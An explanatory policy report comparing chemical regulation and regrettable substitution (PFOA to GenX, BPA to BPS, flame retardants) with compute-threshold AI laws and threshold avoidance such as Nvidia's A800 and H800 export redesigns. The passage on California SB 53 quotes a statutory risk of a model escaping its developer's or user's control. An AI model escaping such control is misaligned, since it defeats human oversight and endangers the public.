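# Regulating AI capabilities as a class rather than model by model

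## How chemicals and AI models are regulated one at a time

Governments regulate most industrial chemicals one substance at a time, and they have begun to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in a similar way. In both fields, the maker may have to test each product, report on it, limit its use or, for some chemicals, stop selling it. The weakness of this approach in chemical law is that a manufacturer can change a few atoms in a restricted substance and make a new one that does the same job. The restriction covers only the original, so it does not apply to the new substance. Sometimes the replacement also proves harmful, which is known as regrettable substitution. This happened with PFAS, a family of more than 10,000 very persistent fluorinated chemicals, when manufacturers replaced restricted members with unrestricted ones.

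An AI law could have the same gap. If it covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, a developer could use slightly less and build a model with nearly the same abilities that the law doesn't cover. Chemical regulators have tried two remedies: restricting a whole class of substances at once, including those nobody has made yet, and exempting only the uses that society cannot do without. Whether either would suit AI depends in part on how similar the two regulatory systems already are.

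### Substance-by-substance control

The European Union's main chemicals law is a 2006 regulation called REACH, short for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. It starts from the rule "no data, no market". A company that makes or imports one tonne or more of a substance per year must first register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit data on its properties. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Below 10 tonnes, the company supplies fairly basic results, such as skin irritation and a test for mutations in bacteria. Studies of repeated exposure and screening for reproductive harm are required from 10 tonnes, and longer animal studies at higher tonnages.

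Registering a substance does not mean the agency has approved it. The agency checks that each file is complete but examines only some in depth, and the company may sell the substance in the meantime. If a case is made against the substance, the European Commission can later restrict it, which may mean banning some or all uses, or add it to a list of substances that companies may use only with a specific authorisation.

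The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, which Congress overhauled in 2016, governs chemicals in the United States. The roughly 62,000 substances on the first official inventory stayed on the market, and companies had no general duty to test them. Before producing a substance that is not on the inventory, a manufacturer must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days' notice. The notice must include whatever safety data the company has, but the law sets no minimum set of tests, so EPA staff often estimate the hazards from similar molecules. Since 2016 the agency has had to reach a finding on each new substance before production can begin, and if it has too little information to judge, it must impose limits by order.

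For existing chemicals, the burden falls on EPA, which has to choose a substance, evaluate its risks over about three years, and then write a rule. This can be very slow: EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, a federal court threw out most of the ban in 1991, and the agency did not complete another asbestos ban until 2024.

Neither the EU nor the US automatically extends a restriction on one chemical to its untested relatives. In the EU, a company can sell less than a tonne of such a relative each year without registering it, and a few tonnes with little data in the registration. In the US, the company usually doesn't have to notify anyone if the relative is already on the inventory. If the relative is new, reviewers may rely on its similarity to the restricted chemical, which is also what made it an attractive replacement. That similarity can warn them of a hazard, but only if someone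 has already studied the hazard.

### How the law picks out an AI model

AI laws describe a group of models rather than listing them by name, and developers have duties for each model in the group. The group is usually frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. That description is too loose for a statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that an undefined term would leave companies guessing, and some would comply too much and others too little.

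Lawmakers have mostly settled on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. For a standard language model a common estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the word fragments in the training text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the threshold in EU law and well under half of the one in American state laws. A threshold, here and throughout, is a measured value at which a legal duty or a company's own safeguard begins to apply.

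An alternative to counting operations is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. For example, evaluators might give a model software with a security flaw and see whether it can find and exploit the flaw. This is closer to what regulators worry about. But developers can only run the test once they have a model, whereas they can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check a compute figure more easily. The drawback of using compute, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains, is that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can build highly capable models with less compute, and a fixed compute threshold starts to miss them.

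Legislators have known about this problem for some time. An earlier version of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. The second test in effect extended the bill to near-copies. The final version replaced that test with a condition that training cost more than $100 million, which narrowed the bill.

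### The legal triggers now on the books

Four laws now attach duties to AI models above a compute threshold. For the EU AI Act, the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, on the European Commission's information site, gives the threshold, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out the duties. The American figures come from the statute text in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, summarizes the Illinois act as the governor signed it in July 2026 and gives the same numbers.

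| Law | Start | Compute test | Revenue test | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | None | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model, including adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
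| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Above $500 million a year for the heavier duties | All frontier developers: a transparency report for each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large ones also: a public safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations | Same as California | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
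| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Above 10^26 operations | Same as California | As in New York, but with a yearly disclosure statement; large developers also need a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU threshold is ten times lower than the American one, and crossing it, at 10^25 FLOP, creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the regulated category. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, may argue that its model does not belong there. The Commission can also bring in a model below the line if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. The three state laws classify a general-purpose model as a frontier model solely by whether it exceeds 10^26 operations, however capable it is. California's Department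 of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition, but a recommendation does not change the statute.

The revenue test adds a second filter, which applies to the company rather than the model, so the state laws are partly rules about developers. A company that trains a model above 10^26 operations but takes in less than $500 million a year, counting its affiliates, still has to publish a basic transparency report and report serious incidents. It does not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments, and at least in New York and Illinois, the fines in the table apply only to large developers. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how an amendment replaced New York's compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test and cut the maximum fines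 by 90%.

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. New York and Illinois copied the definition almost word for word.

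Enforcement has barely begun. The Commission's powers over model providers date from August 2026, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising it despite calls from experts and EU governments. A threshold can therefore become outdated both by covering models that are no longer exceptional and by missing efficient ones that are.

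### Company safety frameworks

Before any of these laws existed, the leading developers had written rules for themselves. These company safety frameworks are if-then commitments. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and describes the level at which it would become a serious concern. It then tests its new models for that capability. If a model reaches that level, the company must have certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, in some cases, before using it widely in-house. The safeguards are typically tighter security, to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and limits on use, such as filters that block dangerous requests.

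When a model's result is near a threshold, the developer judges how to treat it. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

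The state laws make these voluntary documents mandatory. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its capability thresholds, what mitigations follow from its assessments, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights and how it decides that a modified model has changed enough to need a new report. The statute sets no capability thresholds of its own and doesn't specify the safeguards. New York's law is slightly more demanding because it requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each item, while California's requires only a description of how it "approaches" them, but the company still decides the substance.

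A large developer in New York or Illinois can be fined for breaking its own framework. This gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but it may also give them a reason to promise less. The Illinois audit does not remove this problem, because the auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements and how good its internal controls are. An auditor could report full compliance with a framework whose thresholds are too high.

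The American system has two stages. The law requires a framework for a model only if its compute exceeds 10^26 operations, and the company then uses its own evaluations to determine which safeguards the model needs. The law doesn't require the second stage for a large developer's model under that limit, even if the model would have crossed one of the company's capability thresholds.

### Bans and duties

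Chemical rules often lead to bans. A restriction under REACH or TSCA can make it illegal to sell a substance for some or all uses. Most AI rules in force instead require testing, disclosure or safeguards. A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 or 10^26 operations can keep selling it if the developer meets the legal requirements for models above that threshold.

There are exceptions. The EU AI Act bans some practices outright, whichever model is involved, so a developer cannot avoid a ban by switching models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases and, from December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. The Commission can also act against an individual model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) includes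 restricting a model's availability among the powers that took effect in August. In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but this depends on filing a form and paying a share of the costs, not on how the model performs in any test.

Most AI law is therefore closer to REACH registration, or to the notice a manufacturer sends to EPA, than to a chemical ban. A manufacturer that avoids a ban by selling a near-copy of the banned chemical keeps a market it would otherwise have lost. An AI developer that stays below a compute threshold could have sold its model either way. It avoids the cost of evaluations, the publicity of a report and the exposure to fines, which is probably a weaker motive. For the public, avoiding a chemical ban keeps a harmful substance in use, while staying below a compute threshold may let a capable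 model reach users without the tests that would have shown whether it was dangerous.

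## Regrettable substitution: banned chemicals replaced by close relatives

When a chemical is banned, manufacturers that used it usually still have customers who want non-stick pans, printed receipts or fire-resistant sofas. They can redesign the product to work without the chemical or replace it with another that does the same job. The quickest replacement is often a close relative. As *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* explains, similar molecules tend to function in similar ways, and a factory can switch between them without much change to its processes or product tests. Because the molecules are similar, the replacement is also likely to have similar toxic effects.

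Regrettable substitution means replacing a restricted product with a close relative that turns out to be harmful as well. The term first appeared in the research literature in 2011, and its definition varies. In *Preventing regrettable substitution through regulatory frameworks*, Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) include replacements that are as harmful as the original and those that cause a different kind of harm, which they call burden-shifting. *Grouping strategies* also counts replacements that nobody has tested broadly enough. That seems too broad, since using a poorly tested chemical only risks regrettable substitution, and the chemical may turn out to be harmless.

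A successful substitution can begin the same way as a regrettable one and differ only in its outcome. When spray-can makers stopped using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone, many switched to butane or simple pumps. Butane is flammable, but it does not damage the ozone layer, and few people regret the change.

Deliberate evasion depends on how and why a company changes a product. In threshold avoidance, a company changes a product so that it falls outside a rule but keeps most of what the rule targeted. The changed product may prove harmless, while a company that replaces a banned chemical in good faith may choose one that proves toxic. Ordinary product changes, such as a switch to a cheaper ingredient, are not responses to a restriction. Regrettable substitution follows pressure to stop using a chemical, but that pressure need not be a formal ban, and in the best-documented case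 it was a voluntary agreement.

### From PFOA to GenX

PFOA (perfluorooctanoic acid) is a PFAS with a chain of eight carbon atoms, seven bonded to fluorine and the last forming an acid group. DuPont used it to make fluoropolymers, plastics such as Teflon. Under a stewardship program EPA launched in 2006, eight manufacturers agreed to work towards eliminating PFOA and related chemicals from emissions and products by 2015. DuPont's replacement was a process called GenX, a name that now commonly refers to the process's two main chemicals, HFPO dimer acid and its ammonium salt. HFPO dimer acid has six carbon atoms instead of eight, and an oxygen atom interrupts the chain, but it keeps the acid group and the carbon-fluorine bonds that make PFAS persistent.

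According to EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Values for Hexafluoropropylene Oxide (HFPO) Dimer Acid* (2021), DuPont notified the agency of both GenX chemicals in 2008 and submitted two 28-day studies, one in mice and one in rats, along with shorter tests. In 2009 EPA ended its review with a consent order that required more testing, including a reproductive study in mice and a two-year cancer study in rats. DuPont began replacing PFOA with GenX that year. It completed the reproductive study in 2010 and the cancer study in 2013, so GenX had been in use for about four years before the cancer results were available.

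The cancer study found liver tumors in female rats and pancreatic tumors in males, which EPA rated as "suggestive evidence" that GenX could cause cancer in people. Other animal studies found damage to the liver and kidneys, weaker immune responses and delayed development in offspring. In 2012, researchers found GenX chemicals in North Carolina's Cape Fear River. At one drinking water plant on the river, treated water averaged 631 nanograms per litre in 2013, and a later experiment there showed that ozone and carbon filters removed very little. Some of this contamination came from sources other than the substitution. Chemours, which DuPont spun off in 2015 with its GenX business, has said that GenX chemicals had entered the river for decades as a by-product of other processes.

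Whether GenX appears more or less toxic than PFOA depends on which year's EPA figures are used. EPA expresses a chemical's toxicity as a reference dose, the amount a person could take in every day for life without expected harm, so a lower figure means a more toxic chemical. Food Packaging Forum reported the GenX figures and the PFOA figure that applied in 2021, and EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Assessment for Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA)* (2025) gives the current PFOA figure.

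| Year | GenX reference dose (ng per kg of body weight per day) | PFOA reference dose (same unit) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | None | 20 |
| 2018 | 80 (draft) | 20 |
| 2021 | 3 (final) | 20 |
| 2024 | 3 | 0.03 |

GenX looked four times safer than PFOA in 2018. In 2021 it looked nearly seven times more toxic, and Bloomberg Law's *EPA Declares GenX Most Toxic of ‘Forever Chemicals’ Quartet* (2021) reported that it was the most toxic of the four PFAS that EPA had reviewed. Since 2024 it has looked a hundred times safer than PFOA. This last change came about because EPA revised its view of PFOA, using human studies of vaccine response, birth weight and cholesterol, and it involved no new finding about GenX.

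The two current figures are also less comparable than they seem. For GenX, EPA had only animal data. It converted the dose that began to affect the livers of mice into a human equivalent of 0.01 mg per kg per day, and then divided by a series of uncertainty factors:

0.01 ÷ (10 × 3 × 10 × 10) ≈ 0.000003 mg per kg per day, or 3 ng

The factors allow for differences among people, differences between mice and people, gaps in the data, and the short duration of the mouse study. The last two together lower the figure for GenX a hundredfold, so its strictness partly reflects missing studies.

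In April, EPA (2024) limited GenX in drinking water to 10 ng per litre, about one-sixtieth of the concentration in the water that the plant on the Cape Fear River supplied in 2013. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, EPA proposed in May 2026 to rescind this limit, after telling a court that it had not followed the required comment procedures. EPA would keep the limits for PFOA and its relative PFOS but allow two more years to comply. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) noted that neither change was final on 21 November. If both take effect, federal drinking water rules will limit PFOA but not GenX, its replacement.

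### From bisphenol A to bisphenol S

Bisphenol A (BPA) is an ingredient in hard, clear plastics and the resin that lines food cans, and it develops the print on till receipts. It can also imitate estrogen. Its molecule has two carbon rings, each with an oxygen-hydrogen group, joined by a small carbon bridge. Bisphenol S (BPS) has the same two rings joined by a bridge of sulfur and oxygen, and bisphenol F (BPF) has them joined by a simpler carbon bridge.

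Regulators restricted BPA one use at a time. *Time Patterns in Internal Human Exposure Data to Bisphenols, Phthalates, DINCH* lists an EU ban in baby bottles in June 2011, a 2012 French law banning it from all food contact materials, and an EU limit for receipt paper that was adopted in 2016 and took effect in 2020. Many paper companies switched to BPS. They had more than three years to prepare, so lack of notice can't be the whole explanation.

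BPA had been studied for decades, but regulators had much less hazard data on BPS and BPF when volumes of both rose substantially, as Dosunmu and colleagues note. Researchers were already detecting numerous substitutes in people and the environment by the time the receipt-paper limit took effect, according to *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment with high throughput animal-free methods*. Later evidence has mostly been unfavorable. *Development and child health in a world of synthetic chemicals*, a 2024 review, describes emerging data that the substitutes disrupt hormones as BPA does. The European Chemicals Agency added BPS to its list of substances of very high concern in January 2023.

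Urine samples show that BPA exposure fell among American women, while a national rise in BPS exposure is plausible but poorly measured. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey tests about 5,000 people a year. *Determining EDC exposure* reports the survey's averages for women in micrograms per gram of creatinine, which corrects for how dilute the urine is. BPA fell by more than half, from 2.8 in 2003–04 to 1.2 in 2015–16. BPS rose from 0.48 in 2013–14 to 0.53 in 2015–16, but the margins of error for those two rounds overlap, and the survey has no earlier figures for BPS.

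More recent local data point the same way. *Disentangling the Multifactorial Influences on Diabetes Risk Among Rural Communities* reports on samples taken about seven years after the last national ones. BPS was detected in every participant, at higher levels than BPA, which was undetectable in 51% of them. A rural sample can't represent a whole country, but these results are what one would expect if BPS had kept replacing BPA.

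### Flame retardants

For years, furniture makers treated polyurethane foam with polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs), whose molecules have two carbon rings carrying bromine atoms. PBDEs escape into house dust, build up in the body and can harm brain development. The American manufacturer of the main PBDE mixture used in foam agreed with the government to stop making it at the end of 2004.

Some of the replacements still contained brominated rings. Others were organophosphates, in which three carbon-based groups surround a phosphorus atom, and several of these contained chlorine. The organophosphates are less closely related to PBDEs than GenX is to PFOA. Their main similarity to PBDEs is that they are used for the same purpose, though the chlorinated ones also contain a similar type of atom. *Project TENDR*, a 2016 consensus statement on chemicals and brain development, objected that many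 of the replacements resembled known neurotoxic chemicals and that nobody had adequately assessed their effects on developing brains. For some of these chemicals, it is still more accurate to say that testing is inadequate than that harm is proven.

In 1977, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a brominated organophosphate called tris from children's sleepwear. Clothing makers switched to a chlorinated version, but soon dropped that too after laboratory tests suggested it could damage DNA. No rule barred chlorinated tris from furniture, however, and after 2004 it became a common flame retardant in American sofas. California added it to its list of carcinogens in 2011.

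The chain has continued with TCPP, another chlorinated organophosphate. *From Buildings to the Environment* describes how TCPP replaced brominated flame retardants and then a chlorinated relative, TCEP, and now raises concerns about its own hazards. CDC's *National Report on Human Exposure to Environmental Chemicals* gives the median level of a TCPP breakdown product in Americans' urine as 0.12 micrograms per litre in 2011–12 and 0.16 in 2013–14. These levels show that people are exposed to TCPP, but the apparent rise is within the margin of error.

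### Why one restriction led to the next

In these cases, regulators acted on a chemical after years of evidence had built up against it, and there was much less evidence about the replacement when it came into use. Dosunmu, Whiting and colleagues argue in *The unintentional role of chemical regulation in regrettable substitution* (2025) that the regulatory system itself helps produce this pattern. Their main example is the slow move from regulating PFOS, an eight-carbon relative of PFOA used in firefighting foam and stain repellents, to regulating PFAS as a whole.

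The American manufacturer 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS by the end of 2002. Customers still wanted it, no law prohibited making it, and other producers took over. The EU first restricted PFOS in 2006. It then addressed other chemicals in the same family one at a time, classifying PFOA as toxic to reproduction in 2010 and listing it as a substance of very high concern in 2013. Five European countries did not propose restricting the whole family until February 2023, about 16 years after the first restriction. Members of the Stockholm Convention, a global treaty on persistent pollutants, acted no faster. They listed PFOS in 2009, PFOA in 2019 and PFHxS, which companies had used as an alternative to the other two, in 2022.

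Dosunmu and colleagues call this a regulatory arms race. Evidence against a chemical takes years to accumulate, and much of it comes from exposure that has already happened. Once regulators act, they want the old chemical gone quickly, so they keep phase-out periods and exemptions short. The company then needs a replacement by a deadline that may fall before long-term toxicity tests are finished. If a replacement does badly in a test, the company has to start its search again. Companies can register a chemical in the EU before it has had a scientific review, so the replacement can be on sale in the meantime. Dosunmu and colleagues cite a count of at least 531 registered PFAS, and propose that the agency screen for the most serious hazards before it registers a substance.

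The evidence covers only one family of chemicals, so it can't show how much of the pattern comes from regulation and how much from demand for products that repel both oil and water. The American phase-outs of PFOS and PFOA were voluntary, but substitutes still followed. This suggests pressure to give up one named chemical is enough to prompt substitution, even without a law.

### Replacements that are partly better

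Many of the PFAS that replaced PFOS and PFOA have shorter carbon chains. Dosunmu and colleagues report that these generally accumulate less in the body and are less toxic. But they persist in the environment and travel easily in water. Manufacturers may also need more of them, because eight-carbon chains repel oil and water best. If a replacement is half as toxic but a product needs twice as much of it, most of the gain disappears. And because the chemical does not break down, it keeps building up in the environment.

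Other replacements had longer chains than the PFAS they replaced. Post (2025) examined two types of these in *Obtaining and evaluating information on the use, release, and health effects*. They may be at least as toxic and as prone to accumulate as the originals, and companies used and released them without regulators knowing.

A substitution is regrettable, in the broader sense of the term, if the replacement chemical also turns out to be harmful. Many short-chain PFAS meet this definition, though they would not meet a narrower one that required the replacement to be as harmful as the original. The broader definition fits the cases better, but it means that a regrettable substitution can still leave people better off than before. The fair comparison is with the alternatives a company could have chosen, including a product with no PFAS.

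CFCs were themselves a replacement. Industry developed them from the late 1920s because earlier refrigerants such as ammonia and sulfur dioxide were toxic, corrosive or flammable. CFCs were none of these things, but they were so stable that they reached the upper atmosphere intact, where they destroyed ozone. After governments agreed to phase them out in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industry moved to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), partly by way of an intermediate group. HFCs contain no chlorine, so they do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, the most common one in car air conditioners warms the climate well over a thousand times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

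HFCs are close relatives of CFCs and do harm, so they fit the definition of regrettable substitution, though awkwardly. Scientists knew early on that HFCs would warm the climate, but CFCs are several times worse per kilogram. HFCs became a problem as growing demand for cooling increased their use. Without controls, they might have added 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase them down as well. Governments had knowingly accepted the main risk of HFCs to deal with a more urgent one, a choice most people would probably make again, so the case belongs under burden-shifting.

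### The dispute over intent

Cordner, Allgeyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Regrettable for whom?* that the word "regrettable" suggests an unfortunate accident. They studied GenX through interviews, lawsuits, newspaper articles and documents from regulators and industry, and concluded that the outcome was foreseeable. They attribute it to loopholes in the law, regulators who held back from using their powers, and an economic system that rewards harmful growth. They prefer the term "detrimental substitution" because the outcome benefited industry and harmed the public.

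There is fairly good evidence that the substitute's risks were foreseeable. When EPA ordered more tests in 2009, it relied partly on what it knew about other PFAS. The 28-day mouse study that DuPont submitted in 2008 had already suggested liver damage. EPA took from it a starting dose of 0.1 mg per kg per day, which matched the no-effect dose from the later reproductive study. DuPont also knew a good deal about PFOA. In 1961, one of its toxicologists had urged care in handling the chemical, and in 2004 EPA took action against the company for failing to report risk information between 1981 and 2001, which led to a $10.25 million penalty.

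The case for intent to harm is much weaker than the case for foresight of risk. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) uses DuPont's six decades of PFOA emissions to study when litigation, regulation and reputation all fail to deter a company, so that it can profit from doing harm. Such incentives would explain why a company might choose a risky substitute even if nobody there wanted the harm. But the paper studies PFOA, so it doesn't show what DuPont's managers expected of GenX.

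There are also arguments for the substitution itself. DuPont notified EPA, ran the tests the agency ordered and added some of its own. GenX seems to leave the human body much faster than PFOA. In 2017–18 researchers tested the blood of 344 people in Wilmington, which draws water from the Cape Fear River, and found no GenX above 2 nanograms per millilitre, whereas a national survey had found PFOA in more than 98% of blood samples. The Wilmington result is weaker than it looks, because the sampling coincided with new controls on releases and the test could not detect lower levels. Chemours has contested EPA's assessment, and in March 2022 its lawyers asked the agency to withdraw it. EPA (2022) replied that June and has not changed the reference dose. The Intercept's *Chemours Claims Toxic PFAS Chemical GenX Protects the Climate* (2022) reports that the company has also argued that the shift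 away from fossil fuels depends on GenX.

If the defense is right, the mistake was more in letting GenX into a river that supplied drinking water than in choosing it. The disagreement matters for policy because better tests would prevent many accidents but would help less when a company and its regulator already suspect a hazard and production goes ahead while they wait for results, as happened with GenX. Cordner and colleagues therefore ask for more vigorous use of existing law as well as more transparency.

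### When substitution goes wrong

These cases help identify the conditions that make a bad outcome more likely, but we can't estimate a failure rate from them, because researchers collected them as failures and few papers cover replacements that cause no trouble. The most obvious condition is similarity between the old and new chemicals. *Integrate & balance aspects for safe and sustainable innovation* advises suspicion of any replacement that works in the old process without changes, since it so often comes from the same chemical class.

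Even a company that looks beyond close chemical relatives can choose a harmful replacement if it tests too narrowly. A firm under pressure over one hazard tends to check the replacement for that hazard and overlook others. *Alternatives Assessment Frameworks* recounts that in the late 1990s, companies increasingly replaced two solvents that were known or suspected carcinogens with 1-bromopropane. Within months, doctors reported severe nerve damage in workers who used it. The US National Toxicology Program later concluded that 1-bromopropane probably causes cancer too.

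Data requirements that depend on sales volume make this worse. A replacement usually sells in small amounts at first, so under REACH its maker has to submit the least data just when a ban on the old chemical is about to increase demand. *Modernizing persistence–bioaccumulation–toxicity (PBT) assessment* points out that several substitutes can split a banned chemical's market, each staying below the one-tonne registration limit. In their 2026 paper, drawing on 31 interviews with people in industry, government and research, Dosunmu and colleagues recommend requiring fuller data for any replacement of a restricted chemical, whatever its tonnage.

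Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* argues that the burden of proof on EPA has kept suspect chemicals in use, and cites an estimate that the agency would need 1,500 years to clear its backlog. Some laws now require a safer replacement, but their wording can still allow a poor one. Goldman (2025), in *The Forever Fight Against Forever Chemicals*, criticizes three California laws that require manufacturers to replace PFAS with "the least toxic alternative". He argues the phrase is so ambiguous that a company could comply and still sell something hazardous.

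How much harm a mistake does depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. When an employer stops using a dangerous solvent, the exposure ends, but a persistent chemical stays in soil and water after production stops. EPA cites a 2021 calculation that contaminated groundwater was carrying about 32 kilograms of PFAS a year into five tributaries of the Cape Fear River. GenX and one related compound made up 61% of the PFAS the researchers measured.

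## Threshold avoidance: AI chips and tracking software redesigned around a rule

Avoiding a numerical threshold can be much easier than replacing a restricted chemical. To replace a chemical, as DuPont did when it introduced GenX, a company has to find another molecule that does the same job. When a rule depends on a number, such as a car's weight or a chip's speed, the company may only have to change that number.

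Threshold avoidance differs from compliance because the changed product keeps most of what the rule was meant to limit. Suppose a law taxes cars that burn more than a certain amount of fuel but exempts trucks. A carmaker complies if it builds a more efficient engine to get under the limit. If it instead fits removable rear seats so that the same car counts as a truck, it has avoided the threshold. Unlike a smuggler, it has not broken the law, because the changed car really is outside the rule.

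### When a redesign pays

A company has a reason to redesign a product when

cost of being covered > cost of the redesign + value lost

The cost of being covered is what the company loses if it leaves the product unchanged. This means lost sales under a ban, and might mean testing and paperwork under a milder rule. The value lost is the profit the company gives up because customers like the changed product less.

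In an invented example, a chip company expects to sell 100,000 chips abroad at a profit of $5,000 each, but a new export rule bars the chip, which would cost the company $500 million. Its engineers could get the chip under the limit for $50 million, but customers would pay $1,000 less for each one, or $100 million less in all. The company redesigns the chip because losing $150 million is better than losing $500 million.

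The company has no reason to redesign the chip if it expects the regulator to close the gap before it can recover the $50 million engineering cost. It makes $4,000 on each redesigned chip, so it has to sell 12,500 of them to break even. If the rule had only required a $20 million test, the company would have run the test instead.

A redesign undermines a rule most when the rule measures something that customers and regulators don't care much about. The company can then give up the measured feature and keep the product about as useful to customers, and as worrying to regulators, as before.

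### Heavier cars in Japan

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, measured this kind of response among carmakers. Japan sets lower fuel-economy targets for heavier cars, and the targets fall in steps. For most of the 2000s, the target was 13 km per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for a car of exactly 1,520 kg. A manufacturer could cut a 1,500 kg car's target by nearly a fifth by adding 20 kg.

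Ito and Sallee sorted the car models on sale from 2001 to 2008 into 10 kg bands. They drew a smooth curve through the bands away from the steps, then compared it with the number of models at each step. The band starting at 1,520 kg held 3.75 times as many models as the curve predicted. In 2009 the government introduced new standards with steps at different weights, and models began to cluster at those weights instead, which customers' tastes can't easily explain.

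They estimated that about 10% of models had gained weight because of the rule, by an average of 110 kg. The true average may be higher, since their method assumes that no car moved up more than one step. The extra weight increased fuel use, which the standard was meant to reduce, and made the cars more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee roughly estimated that the added deaths cost about $1 billion a year.

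Weight-based targets were still more efficient than a single target for every car, because they spread the burden more evenly. But they cost twice as much as a single target combined with a market in which carmakers could trade credits. Both findings come from the version of the study published in 2018, which High (2018) summarizes in *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds*.

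Companies don't always respond to a threshold. Ito and Sallee mention earlier research suggesting that livestock farms shrank to stay under a size limit. But when other researchers looked for the same behavior under the US Clean Air Act, which exempts small firms, they found no evidence of it, although firms did favor counties with looser rules.

### The A800 and H800

The best-documented case in AI involves the chips used to train and run models. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that controls exports, began requiring a license to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed (the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips) of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

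The performance score multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

Its interconnect ran at 600 GB/s, so the chip barely met both limits. The second limit was there because developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow connections leave the chips waiting.

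The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia needed to get below just one of them. It made a version of the A100 for China, the A800, with the interconnect cut to 400 GB/s and the other specifications nearly unchanged. It then made the H800 by changing its newer and much faster H100 in the same way. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes these redesigns as legal. BIS came to believe that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Later events support that view. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

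### Performance density

In October 2023, a year after the first rule, BIS dropped the interconnect limit. The rule then covered the A800 and H800, since both scored above the remaining limit of 4,800. But a buyer could still get the same computing power from a larger number of weaker chips. BIS could have lowered the limit to 1,600, but CSET explains that this alone would have also covered gaming chips and discontinued models that the government did not want to control.

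BIS instead added a second measure, performance density:

performance density = performance score ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters

A high density usually means a newer and more efficient chip. Rhodium Group's *All In*, an analysis of the new rules, gives the A100's area as 826 square millimeters:

4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

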